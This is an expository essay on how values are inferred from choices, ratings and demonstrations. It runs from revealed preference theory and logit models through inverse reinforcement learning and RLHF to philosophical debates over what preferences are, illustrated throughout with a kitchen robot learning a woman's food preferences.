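# Inferring human values from choices, ratings and demonstrations

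## How choices, ratings and demonstrations become estimates of value

Preference inference means estimating what people value from what they do. Economists use travellers' choices of route and fare to estimate how much travellers value a shorter commute. Online shops and streaming services estimate customers' tastes from purchases and ratings, and AI developers use people's comparisons of two answers to estimate what makes an answer good. Nobody can observe the values directly, so every estimate depends on both data and an assumption about how values lead to behaviour.

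Suppose a kitchen robot plans and cooks dinners for a woman called Ana. It has three months of her grocery receipts, her star ratings of the meals it served, and video of her cooking for herself.

A receipt shows that Ana bought dried pasta, but not whether the shop had fresh pasta that day, whether she noticed it, or whether she was buying for someone else. It also doesn't show her beliefs, and a belief can reverse what a choice implies about a person's preferences. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi thinking that it is avocado. Anyone who concludes from this that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam will choose to eat next.

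Ratings can cover dishes that Ana would never have thought of buying. But when she gives a lentil soup four stars, she doesn't state what she is comparing it with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. If Ana rates food the same way, the same soup might earn four stars after a run of bad dinners and three after good ones.

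The video is the richest of these records. It shows the order of the steps, how long Ana spends on each and what she throws away. It does not show her reasons. She may brown the onions for twenty minutes because she likes them dark, or because the phone rang. The video also shows only what she can do, so it will not include a soufflé if she loves soufflé but cannot make one.

### From Samuelson to learned rewards

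Economists were the first to work on inferring what people value from what they buy. By the 1930s they explained demand by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, a number for how well a bundle of goods satisfies them, though most economists thought nobody could measure it. In a 1938 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from observable choices alone and asking what pattern they must follow to be consistent.

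His condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who chooses x when y is available reveals a preference for x over y, and the axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Suppose Ana chooses soup from a menu of soup, omelette and salad, and is later offered soup, omelette and curry. Choosing the omelette would violate the axiom, because both soup and omelette were on both menus. Choosing the curry would not violate it, nor would choosing the omelette from a menu without soup.

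The weak axiom allows some choices that fit no ranking. Ana could choose soup over omelette, omelette over curry and curry over soup, from three menus of two dishes each, without ever reversing her choice between two dishes. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length, and showed that choices satisfying it have the same implications for demand as maximising a utility function. Beck recounts that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

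Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist knows what the consumer would buy at every price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption and worked with a finite list of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a modern statement of his result. A continuous and increasing utility function can account for such a list if and only if the list contains no revealed preference cycle in which, at some step, the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the chosen one.

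Afriat also showed how to build the function, and two weeks of Ana's receipts are enough to see how. In the first week a loaf and a box of eggs cost £1 each, and she buys three of each for £6. In the second week eggs cost £2 a box, and she buys three loaves and one box for £5. The second basket would have cost only £4 in the first week, so she passed it over when she could afford it. The first basket would have cost £9 in the second week, so her second purchase reveals nothing against it. Afriat's method looks for a utility number U for each week and a positive weight λ (the value of one more pound) such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

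U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × [cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices].

With both weights set to 1, these inequalities require the first basket to score between 2 and 4 points more than the second, so scores of 3 and 0 work. The utility of any other basket is the smaller of two quantities: 3 plus its cost at first-week prices minus 6, and its cost at second-week prices minus 5. Two loaves and two boxes of eggs, which Ana has never bought together, have a utility of 1, slightly more than the second basket. But scores of 2 and 0 also satisfy the inequalities, and with them the new basket only ties with the second, so even perfectly consistent data can allow more than one ranking of the baskets.

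Purchases can also fail to reveal the general shape of a person's tastes. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that if ordinary price-and-quantity data fit any utility function under which the consumer can always be made slightly better off, they also fit one that is continuous, increasing and concave. Such data therefore cannot show that a shopper's utility lacks those properties. The fitted function gives a compact description that extends to new prices. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this with physics, where it is useful to describe a ball as rolling down a slope as if to minimise an integral. Researchers still dispute whether a preference is likewise only a pattern in choices or a state of mind behind them.

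Afriat's test is pass or fail, but real people make mistakes, change their moods and differ from one another. Daniel McFadden, an economist who began studying urban travel around 1970, found a way to work with such data. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his work, he split each person's utility from an option into a part shared by everyone with the same observed characteristics, such as age and income, and a part specific to the individual. In his model, each traveller picks the best option, but the analyst cannot see the individual part, so treats it as random and predicts the probability of each choice. Psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce had written similar models, but they treated the choice itself as random.

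McFadden tested the approach on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. As he recalled in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips, while his team predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He added that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses once the trains were running. Errors in estimated tastes can cancel out in a total, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that the estimated tastes are right.

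Computer scientists came to the problem from robotics. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is. The agent uses these scores to work out a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. For Ana's robot, the reward function might score tenderness, cost and washing-up, and the policy might be to lower the heat when the onions start to burn. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the task by inferring the reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they added rules of thumb for choosing among them.

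This method, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), developed separately from a branch of economics that extends McFadden's model to sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that researchers in the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of a new tax or rule, while IRL researchers want to train machines. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose developers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. The resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24 percent better on the developers' measure of quality.

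Demonstrations don't help when people cannot perform the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people which of two video clips, each a second or two long, showed better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these judgements, without a hand-written reward function. The same basic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard part of training AI assistants.

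### The noisy-rationality formula

All these methods need a behavioural model, the assumed link between a person's reward function and what the person does. Afriat's is exact maximisation: the chosen basket is the best one within the budget. The commonest alternative is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. It is also called Boltzmann rationality or the logit model. The probability of an option c is proportional to exp(β × reward of c), or in full

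P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ on the menu, including c itself. The number β sets how closely choices follow rewards.

Suppose that soup is worth 2 to Ana and omelette 1, and that β is 1. The probability that she takes the soup is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 percent. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so the probability is 50 percent. At β = 3 it is 95 percent, and as β grows without limit the model approaches exact maximisation. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, and the scale has no natural zero. Doubling both rewards while halving β also leaves the probability unchanged, so the scale's unit has meaning only once β is fixed.

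To infer values from choices, the robot applies the formula in reverse. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that soup is worth one point more than omelette or that it is worth one point less. With β = 1, a single choice of soup raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73 percent. If Ana picks soup on four evenings out of five, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by e³ to 1, about 20 to 1, and its probability rises to 95 percent. The one omelette only weakens the conclusion, whereas under exact maximisation a mixed record would have contradicted both hypotheses.

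The formula can be justified in more than one way, and the meaning of β depends on the justification. McFadden derived it by assuming that the unobserved parts of utility are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. A low β then means that the analyst knows little about what drives the choice. Jeon and colleagues derived it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, so a low β means that the person chooses less well. If Ana takes the omelette on nights when she gets home late, the robot may not know that reason and may wrongly infer that she is choosing carelessly.

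The model's best-known weakness is its handling of near-duplicates, because it keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities the same whatever else is on the menu. If the menu gains a second lentil soup, identical except for the bowl, the model gives each soup a 42 percent chance of being chosen and cuts the omelette's chance from 27 percent to 16, though a new bowl gives people no reason to choose the omelette less often. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden later helped to develop versions of the model that group similar options together. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula in another way, by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people make some slips however obvious the answer is. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of a judgement never exceeds 95 percent, even when the choice is between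 a perfect backflip and a fall.

### One formula for three kinds of data

Jeon and colleagues propose a way to combine data as different as receipts, ratings and videos in one calculation. Their approach, reward-rational choice, treats each of them as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. Applying the formula requires deciding what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. This translation into robot behaviour, which they call the grounding, is needed because the reward function scores only what the robot does.

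For a comparison, it is easy to decide what the options are and what each stands for, because the options are the two dinners on offer and each stands for itself. A purchase is similar, with the options being the goods on the shelf that Ana can afford. When Ana cooks, the options are all the ways she could have cooked, a set so large that algorithms usually have to approximate the sum in the formula. Ratings are less straightforward. If she can give only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up stands for the dinner she got and the thumbs-down for the dinner she expected, so her rating is a comparison between the two. Switching the robot off can also be treated as a choice. If Ana cuts the power as the robot reaches for the chilli, her alternative was to let it carry on, so she has ranked a half-made dinner above the one that was coming.

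Once each signal has a probability under a given reward function, the robot can multiply the probabilities together, with a separate β for each kind of data if some are noisier than others. This assumes that the signals are independent once the reward function is known. If a headache spoils both Ana's cooking and her ratings, that assumption fails, and the robot will treat the effects of one headache as two independent pieces of evidence about her values.

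The kinds of data also differ in how much they narrow the range of possible reward functions. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, gave a simulated learner five pieces of feedback of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest range, because a demonstration sets one course of action above many others at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range more, because they can rank any two courses of action, including poor ones that no competent person would demonstrate. Compatibly, Jeon and colleagues had found in their own experiments that demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

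A shared formula can still give wrong estimates if it is filled in wrongly. If Ana fries everything because her oven is broken, but the robot assumes she could have baked, it will infer that she dislikes baking and keep that estimate after the oven is fixed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

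Much of the work therefore lies outside the formula. The builder of Ana's robot first has to decide whether it should estimate what she would choose, what she ranks higher in her own mind, or what would make her life go well. The builder also needs a record of what she could have chosen and what she knew at the time. The builder can then estimate a reward function from her demonstrations, ratings and comparisons, and try to separate what she values from the mistakes she makes. The result needs to be checked against what she says she wants. Some of her preferences will never have shown in anything she did or said, and recovering those takes other methods. Finally, the builder has to ask whether an estimate based on data from Ana's kitchen helps predict what her nephew would like for dinner.

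## Deciding what the inference is about

Ana cooks tofu every Monday. She still doesn't like it and enjoys lamb far more, but she thinks people should eat less meat. Her kitchen robot has recorded three months of these Mondays, and its builder has to decide how it should rank the two foods. If the builder wants to predict Ana's choices, tofu comes first on Mondays. If the builder wants to know how she herself ranks them, tofu probably comes first again, but the robot would need to learn her opinion about meat to be sure. If the builder wants to know which food makes her life go better, the answer may be lamb.

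The rankings are answers to different questions, so more data would not show which one is right. Philosophers of economics have argued for decades about which question economists are asking when they infer preferences from choices, and AI researchers have since taken up the argument.

### Three readings of revealed preference theory

Beck finds that "revealed preference theory" refers to three ideas. One is the research programme that began with Samuelson, in which economists fit utility functions to choices without having to decide what a preference is.

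Another is the claim that economists should use only people's choices as evidence, and ignore questionnaires, psychology experiments and brain scans. The last is the claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. On this view, "Ana prefers soup to omelette" means only that Ana would choose soup in some circumstances where she could have had omelette.

Beck calls this last claim a narrow behaviourism, because it concerns only the word "preference" as economists use it. An economist can accept it and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning that she likes it better. Philosophers have argued mostly about this claim, partly because it supports the claim about evidence. If preferences are choices, then evidence about choices seems to be all an economist needs.

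### The arguments from belief and from causality

Sam, who ate wasabi thinking it was avocado, revealed at most a taste for avocado. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, discusses a more ordinary case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who infers from their identical choices that both prefer Bella Napoli will be right about Vincent but wrong about Tony. Beck argues that if preferences were only patterns of choice, a record of choices should be enough to identify them, and here it is not.

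The noisy-rationality formula shows how far a belief can mislead the observer. Suppose Ana faces two covered dishes and knows that one holds soup and the other curry. Let p be the probability that she gives to the soup being on the left, and let d be the reward of soup minus the reward of curry. The expected reward of the left dish then exceeds that of the right dish by

(2p − 1) × d.

If she likes soup one point better and is 90 percent sure that the soup is on the left, the difference is 0.8. If she likes curry one point better and is 90 percent sure that the curry is on the left, then p is 0.1 and the difference is again 0.8. With β = 1, the formula gives her a 69 percent chance of taking the left dish in both cases. The robot cannot tell which dish she likes better from any number of such choices unless it knows what she believed.

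The robot also cannot infer her beliefs from her behaviour alone, because that inference needs an assumption about what she wants. Hausman points out that this is true even of speech. When Amy says "I believe that P", her words are evidence of her belief only if she is trying to tell the truth. The standard theory of consumer demand avoids the problem by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. That assumption is often false when someone buys a used car, though it may be close to true for a loaf of bread.

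According to the argument from causality, a preference that consists in choosing cannot explain the choice. Suppose an economist says that Ana ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference consists in her choosing it, the economist has said only that she chose the dish because she chose it, and no event causes itself. Some defenders of revealed preference accept this consequence. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who denies that his imaginary agent Pandora chooses an option because she prefers it. In his view, her choosing the option is the reason economists say she prefers it.

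Hausman adds an argument from game theory. If Ana moves first in a two-person game, her move may determine which outcomes the other player can choose between. To move well, she needs to rank those outcomes, although she will never choose between them herself. If preferences were only choices, she could not rank them. The same problem arises in elections, where people vote according to who they want to win, though no single voter chooses the winner. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders had confused a reasonable wish for testable theories with a ban on mentioning states of mind.

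### Preferences as total comparative evaluations

Hausman proposes that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, by which he means a ranking that influences choice. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them, so Sam's ranking concerns avocado and not wasabi. It is total because it includes everything that influences the choice except the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do, so Ana's taste for lamb, her opinion about meat and her irritation with the butcher all count.

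Hausman uses "preference" to mean a total ranking, which differs from ordinary speech. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay at home, but I promised to go" is treating her promise as something that competes with her preference. In Hausman's sense she prefers to go, because the promise already counts in her ranking. He defends this usage as the only one that fits what economists do. They assume that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine choices, and that could not be true if preferences left out something that affects a choice. Hausman allows that a total ranking may rest on a whim or may not hold up when the person thinks harder.

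Hausman uses ice cream to illustrate a problem with the assumption. Whether Jack prefers two scoops to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether he is wearing a good suit. A ranking that stays the same in every context therefore has to compare complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops, and nobody has ranked all of those. Hausman treats the complete ranking as an idealisation that works well enough when there are few options and the context hardly changes, as when someone is choosing between three cars.

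### The case for treating preferences as choices

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the need to describe options in detail counts against Hausman. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No single ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings. An economist who wants a consistent ranking has to describe the options much more finely, as coffee on a day without a meeting, when she is not running late and there is enough milk, and so on.

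Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options as specific as coffee-on-a-day-without-meetings. A tired person who makes coffee may be thinking only of coffee. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent, but she has never formed a view about the more specific option. Psychologists have found that people often choose on a feeling, or after looking at only some features of the options. Economists' models also fit many of the choices of rats and pigeons. The models can cover all of these cases if a preference is a choice, but if a preference is a considered judgement, Thoma argues, they apply only to people who have deliberated unusually thoroughly.

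Thoma also denies that interpreting preferences as mental states explains choices any better. When a child swaps one trading card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it", she has told the adults almost nothing, because they want to know whether the card completes a set, wins games or is merely prettier. General likes and dislikes of this kind do explain choices, and Thoma agrees that they are mental states. But an analyst can find them by looking for features that many choices share, whether or not the person also has a detailed mental ranking.

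Hausman answers that choices are no more finely described than thoughts. Observers see only that Thoma drank coffee one day and tea the next, and an economist who has allowed for her drinking tea before meetings will still be surprised when she drinks it because of a sore throat. Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious. He appeals to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in producing behaviour and other mental states. On this view, whatever mechanism makes Thoma drink coffee on most days and tea before meetings can count as her preference, even if she is never aware of most of it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise treat preferences as real but unobservable, as electrons are in physics.

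Thoma objects that calling the whole mechanism a preference adds nothing to the explanation, but Beck thinks it adds something. Suppose an observer has seen a person only on days without meetings and concludes that coffee has a higher utility for her than tea on every day. This fits every choice the observer has seen but misdescribes the mechanism, so it will wrongly predict coffee on the day of her next meeting. Beck's example is strong against anyone who equates preferences with a person's actual choices. It is weaker against Thoma, who also allows preferences to be choices a person would make, because Thoma could reply that the observer was also wrong about what the person would choose.

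Hausman has a separate argument about hypothetical choices. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so his actual choices reveal no preference between them. The prediction that he would choose the toast depends on his being disposed to choose it if he believed that both were available. He argues that a disposition that depends on a belief in this way is already a mental preference.

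#### Putting beliefs into the options

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the argument from belief by changing how the menu is described. She accepts that economists need some information about what people think, but only to say which options they were choosing between. A preference is still a choice, but between options as the person saw them. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions. The description of the options has to fit the person's beliefs about them, and it has to include any feature the person perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado, and Tony chose from a menu without Pizza Vesuvio.

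Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on this account, and that nobody can tell from watching them which choice each has made. Beck objects to the condition about features. The caffeine in a drink belongs in the description and the colour of the mug usually doesn't, and Beck thinks the obvious reason is that caffeine matters to the drinker. An economist who follows the rule is therefore collecting information about motives, even if they call it something else.

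Thoma can partly defend against this. An economist could vary the caffeine and the mug separately, see which one changes people's choices, and write the description without asking why. Beck is right that motives explain the result, but the economist doesn't have to know them to find it. The method becomes impractical when options have many features and each person faces them only once, as with jobs or houses.

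#### Preferences as shorthand

Clarke (2016) argues in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* that an economist can use a model of someone's preferences to predict their choices without believing that it describes their mind. He compares the economist to a physicist who models a ball rolling down a frictionless slope, believing only that the friction is too small to matter. Similarly, an economist can write that Adam prefers kitchenware to films and mean only that Adam's choices follow a certain pattern. In Clarke's example, Adam sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively, though he has no use for it and gets no pleasure from it. The economist's model is wrong about Adam's mind but may still predict how a tax would change his shopping.

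Clarke limits what the model is about, but he does not limit the evidence for it. He imagines researchers who offer people different bundles of x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi, and find that each person picks the bundle with the higher value of

a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(y),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Conor's a is 2/3 and Rose's is 1/4. Offered four Cokes and a Pepsi or two of each, Conor takes the first bundle (0.92 against 0.69) and Rose takes the second (0.69 against 0.35). Measuring a in this way takes a year for each person. If the researchers discover that the skin's electrical response to a drink of Coke predicts a, they can measure a thousand people cheaply. Their model is still only about choices, but some of the evidence for it now comes from skin.

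Clarke explicitly sets aside Hausman's objection from belief and the economist Amartya Sen's worries about people who act for the sake of others. His defence is therefore safest for goods that people know well and buy for themselves.

#### Explanation without a hidden cause

Vredenburgh has answered the argument from causality in two ways. The first, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), is to reject the account of explanation on which the argument depends. She prefers a unificationist account, on which people explain an event by showing that it fits a pattern covering many others. Ana's soup on Tuesday makes more sense once we see that the same ranking fits forty of her other dinners. Thoma quotes an early version of the idea from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, even though mapmakers draw it from the terrain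 alone.

In a later paper, she argues that patterns of choice can also be causes. She uses the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Members of two groups live on a grid, and each moves to the nearest suitable empty square if the share of neighbours from their own group falls below a threshold. When the groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, a threshold below one third produces a random pattern and a higher one produces segregation. Because changing the threshold changes the outcome, the threshold counts as a cause on many accounts of causation.

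The threshold is only a rule of behaviour, and different people may follow it for different reasons. One may be hostile to the other group, another may like a mixed street as long as 40 percent of it is like her, and a third may feel a vague unease. Vredenburgh argues that naming any one of these motives would make the explanation worse, because the segregation would have happened without it. She thinks behavioural explanations also work well when an environment leaves people little freedom, such as when competition forces firms to seek profit whatever their managers think. She grants that states of mind usually better explain why one person chose one option.

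Beck's reply to causal defences of this kind addresses claims that one choice causes another. Many economists assume that someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If the first preference is only a choice, then changing it means changing only what the person does. If somebody jogs her elbow so that she picks up the tea, she will presumably still take the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee is unchanged. The two choices occur together because they have a common cause. This argument doesn't refute the explanation of segregation, which links a lasting rule of behaviour to its effect on a whole town. But Beck would ask how such a rule differs from a mental state as functionalists understand it. Vredenburgh answers that functionalism attributes minds too freely, and that in some models the rule depends as much on the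 surroundings as on the person.

### How far the arguments reach

As Beck says, none of this damages revealed preference theory as a research programme. Economists can still fit utility functions to choices and predict new choices, provided they add information about beliefs where beliefs vary.

The argument from belief shows that evidence other than choices also counts. With the covered dishes, no number of choices can replace one reliable report of what Ana expected to find. Clarke's example shows that this holds even for models that are only about choices. Beck gives another example, from Guala, in which two neighbours both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. One hates fairs, while the other would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to contribute, and he regrets that it won't take place. His regret is evidence that he would pay if others did, and an observer could use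 it before seeing him pay anything.

The claim that preferences are choices fails in its simplest form, which considers only actual choices between goods as an observer would describe them. Thoma's version avoids outright contradiction by including the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options, but it loses the theory's original appeal, the hope of reading preferences directly from behaviour. The argument from causality counts against anyone who treats such preferences as causes of single choices, but it has little force against someone who wants to predict demand or explain what happens to a market or a neighbourhood.

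A builder who wants the robot to act for Ana cannot rely on these surviving defences. Schelling could leave motives out because he was explaining where people ended up living. Someone who wanted to help the residents would need to know whether they were hostile or merely uneasy, because hostile residents might welcome different changes to the street than uneasy ones would.

Hausman concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose. So the mental reading, which treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, describes only human preferences.

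### Sen on sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), his best-known criticism of preference theory, Sen objects that economists use a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest and what she thinks ought to be done. If they define a person's interests by her choices, then anyone who chooses consistently is pursuing her own interests, whether she gives all her money away or keeps it. The idea that people are self-interested is then true by definition, so it gives no information about how they behave.

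Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own. Someone who feels sick at the thought of torture, and acts to stop it, also makes herself feel better. In commitment, a person thinks something is wrong and is ready to act against it even if it doesn't make her feel any worse. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act. This definition leaves out people who do their duty and happen to benefit from it, so he also considered a broader version that includes anyone who would have acted the same way even if it had made them worse off.

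He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. "The smaller one", says the first, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the smaller one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure was worth more to him than the extra fruit, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners. A record of his choices would not distinguish the two motives, because he would pick the small apple in either case.

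Ana buys tofu out of commitment, and the robot's first mistake would be to conclude that she likes it. Suppose a shop starts selling meat-free lamb that tastes like the real thing. Ana will probably switch at once, because she buys tofu to avoid meat. If she bought it for its taste, she would keep buying it. Both explanations fit her first three months of purchases equally well, but they make opposite predictions about the fourth.

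Sen proposed giving people more than one ranking, and adding rankings of those rankings. Ana might rank dinners one way by taste and another way by what she thinks is right. She might also wish she liked tofu, which is a preference about which ranking to have. Hausman thinks Sen gave economists too many concepts of preference and lost the simplicity of their theory. In his scheme, commitments go into the total ranking along with everything else, and that ranking is used only to explain choices. But both reject the idea that the ranking behind a person's choices also measures how well off she is. Hausman's scheme is enough to predict choices from a fixed menu, but when the menu changes, the robot would need the separate reasons that Sen's scheme preserves.

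### Satisfied preferences and welfare

Someone who makes no mistakes can still get what they prefer without being better off. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win a majority in the US Senate, though she knows that the result won't affect her interests, or even that a Democratic majority would be better for her. If the Republicans win, her preference is satisfied but she is no better off.

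Mistakes widen the gap between what people choose and what is good for them. Sam got the spoonful she reached for and Adam got his kitchenware, but both had made mistakes. Behavioural welfare economists try to correct for such errors before drawing conclusions about welfare. Adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to a lack of options, pose a different difficulty, because a person who has them may be choosing exactly what she wants.

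Choices can still be useful evidence of welfare. If Ana has eaten both soups many times, is buying only for herself and isn't acting on principle or compulsion, her choice is a good sign of which one will please her more. The evidence gets weaker as these conditions fail. Treating a choice as evidence of welfare also requires a theory of what makes a life go well. A philosopher who thinks welfare is pleasure will rank Ana's Mondays differently from one who thinks it includes living by one's convictions.

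### The dispute in AI

AI developers often describe a reward model trained on comparisons as a model of human preferences or values, but the data only record which answer a rater picked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use the term "preferentist" for the approach that treats preferences as an adequate representation of values, treats rationality as the satisfaction of preferences, and tries to align AI systems with the preferences of one person or many.

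One of their objections is that a ranking discards meaning. Ana may rank honest criticism of her cooking above flattery because she wants to improve, because she values honesty or because flattery embarrasses her. The ranking is the same in each case, so the robot can't tell from it what she would want said to a guest. Another objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose Ana cannot decide between a career as a chef and one as a teacher. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, an extra £100 a year for the chef would lead her to choose that career. If she still can't decide, the careers aren't equal, and neither is better. A reward function gives every option a number, so it has to treat one career as better or both as equal.

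They also question whether AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all, even if developers could measure them perfectly. The theory of rational choice allows any consistent preferences, including cruel ones. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A school cook, for example, has to follow rules about allergies and hygiene as well as consider what the children would choose.

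A defender of preferences can reply that a reward function can score anything, including whether an action was honest or suited to a role, if the action is described in enough detail. Thoma makes the same move with coffee and tea, and it has the same drawback. The more detailed the descriptions, the harder it is to tell from a list of choices which features mattered. The reply also doesn't resolve the question of cruel preferences. But negotiated standards don't remove the need for inference, since an assistant that follows all of them still has to work out what its user wants for dinner.

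*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), by Edelman and colleagues, develops the alternative, called "thick models of value". It argues that utility functions and preference rankings make it hard to distinguish lasting values from passing wants, and that plain written text has too little structure for a system to reason with reliably. A thick model would represent values and norms in a structured form, including how a person's choices depend on the society around them, so that a system could apply a value in a situation nobody had foreseen. A thick model of Ana might record that she avoids meat on principle, and treat her craving for crisps on a bad day as something else. Behaviour alone doesn't show what separates a value from a craving, so somebody has to decide.

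In August 2026, Smart and colleagues published a review of how 94 papers define values. Some developers write values down instead of inferring them, as Anthropic did in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

### What each target requires

Predicting choices is the least demanding aim for a builder. The robot needs only a record of the options people had and what they chose, and the builder can test it on choices it hasn't seen. But a builder with this aim has no basis for calling any choice a mistake. A shop that predicts Adam's compulsive purchases of kitchenware has succeeded by this standard, and it will sell him more if it acts on the prediction.

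A builder who wants the robot to infer what Ana ranks higher in her own mind must also model her beliefs. The robot then treats what she says as evidence alongside what she does, and it may conclude that she reached for the wrong jar. The builder must also decide whether to put Ana's tastes and principles in one ranking or several. One ranking is easier to fit to the data, but the robot will be slower to infer why the meat-free lamb makes such a difference.

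A robot that aims at Ana's welfare needs a view about what is good for her, which it can't get from her receipts, however many it has. It must also be willing to act on that view when she chooses otherwise. If it serves real lamb on a Monday because she will enjoy it more, Ana can reasonably ask who decided that her enjoyment mattered more than her opinion about meat.

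## Recording what people could choose and what they knew

Whichever target the builder picks, the robot learns from a choice by comparing what Ana took with what she left. Most records include only what she took, so analysts usually assume that she looked at everything on offer and understood it.

### The last apple

Sometimes even a complete list of the options is not enough. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket. When one apple is left, she can take it (y) or take nothing (x), and out of politeness she takes nothing. When the basket also holds a second apple (z), she takes y. Writing C(S) for what she chooses from menu S,

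C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

This breaks the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over y from the smaller basket and y over nothing from the larger one. It also breaks a simpler condition, called the contraction property or property α. If a menu shrinks and the option a person chose from it is still there, they should choose it again. Formally, if B is a subset of A, and an option a belongs to both B and C(A), then a must belong to C(B). The guest chooses y from the larger basket but not from the smaller one, although it is still there. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain that anyone who picks the best option by a fixed ranking satisfies the property. Therefore, no fixed ranking of x, y and z can produce the guest's choices.

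The guest isn't confused, though. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. She has learned something about her host from the longer menu. The apple case involves no new information, only a rule about what to leave for other people.

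The noisy-rationality formula hides this kind of problem. Suppose a robot sees the guest face each basket equally often, and its model sets β = 1 and assigns both apples the same reward. The best-fitting reward for an apple is 0.35 below the reward for taking nothing. The fitted model gives her a 59 percent chance of declining the last apple and the same chance of taking one of two. She follows her rule every time, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent to apples.

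### Redescribing the options

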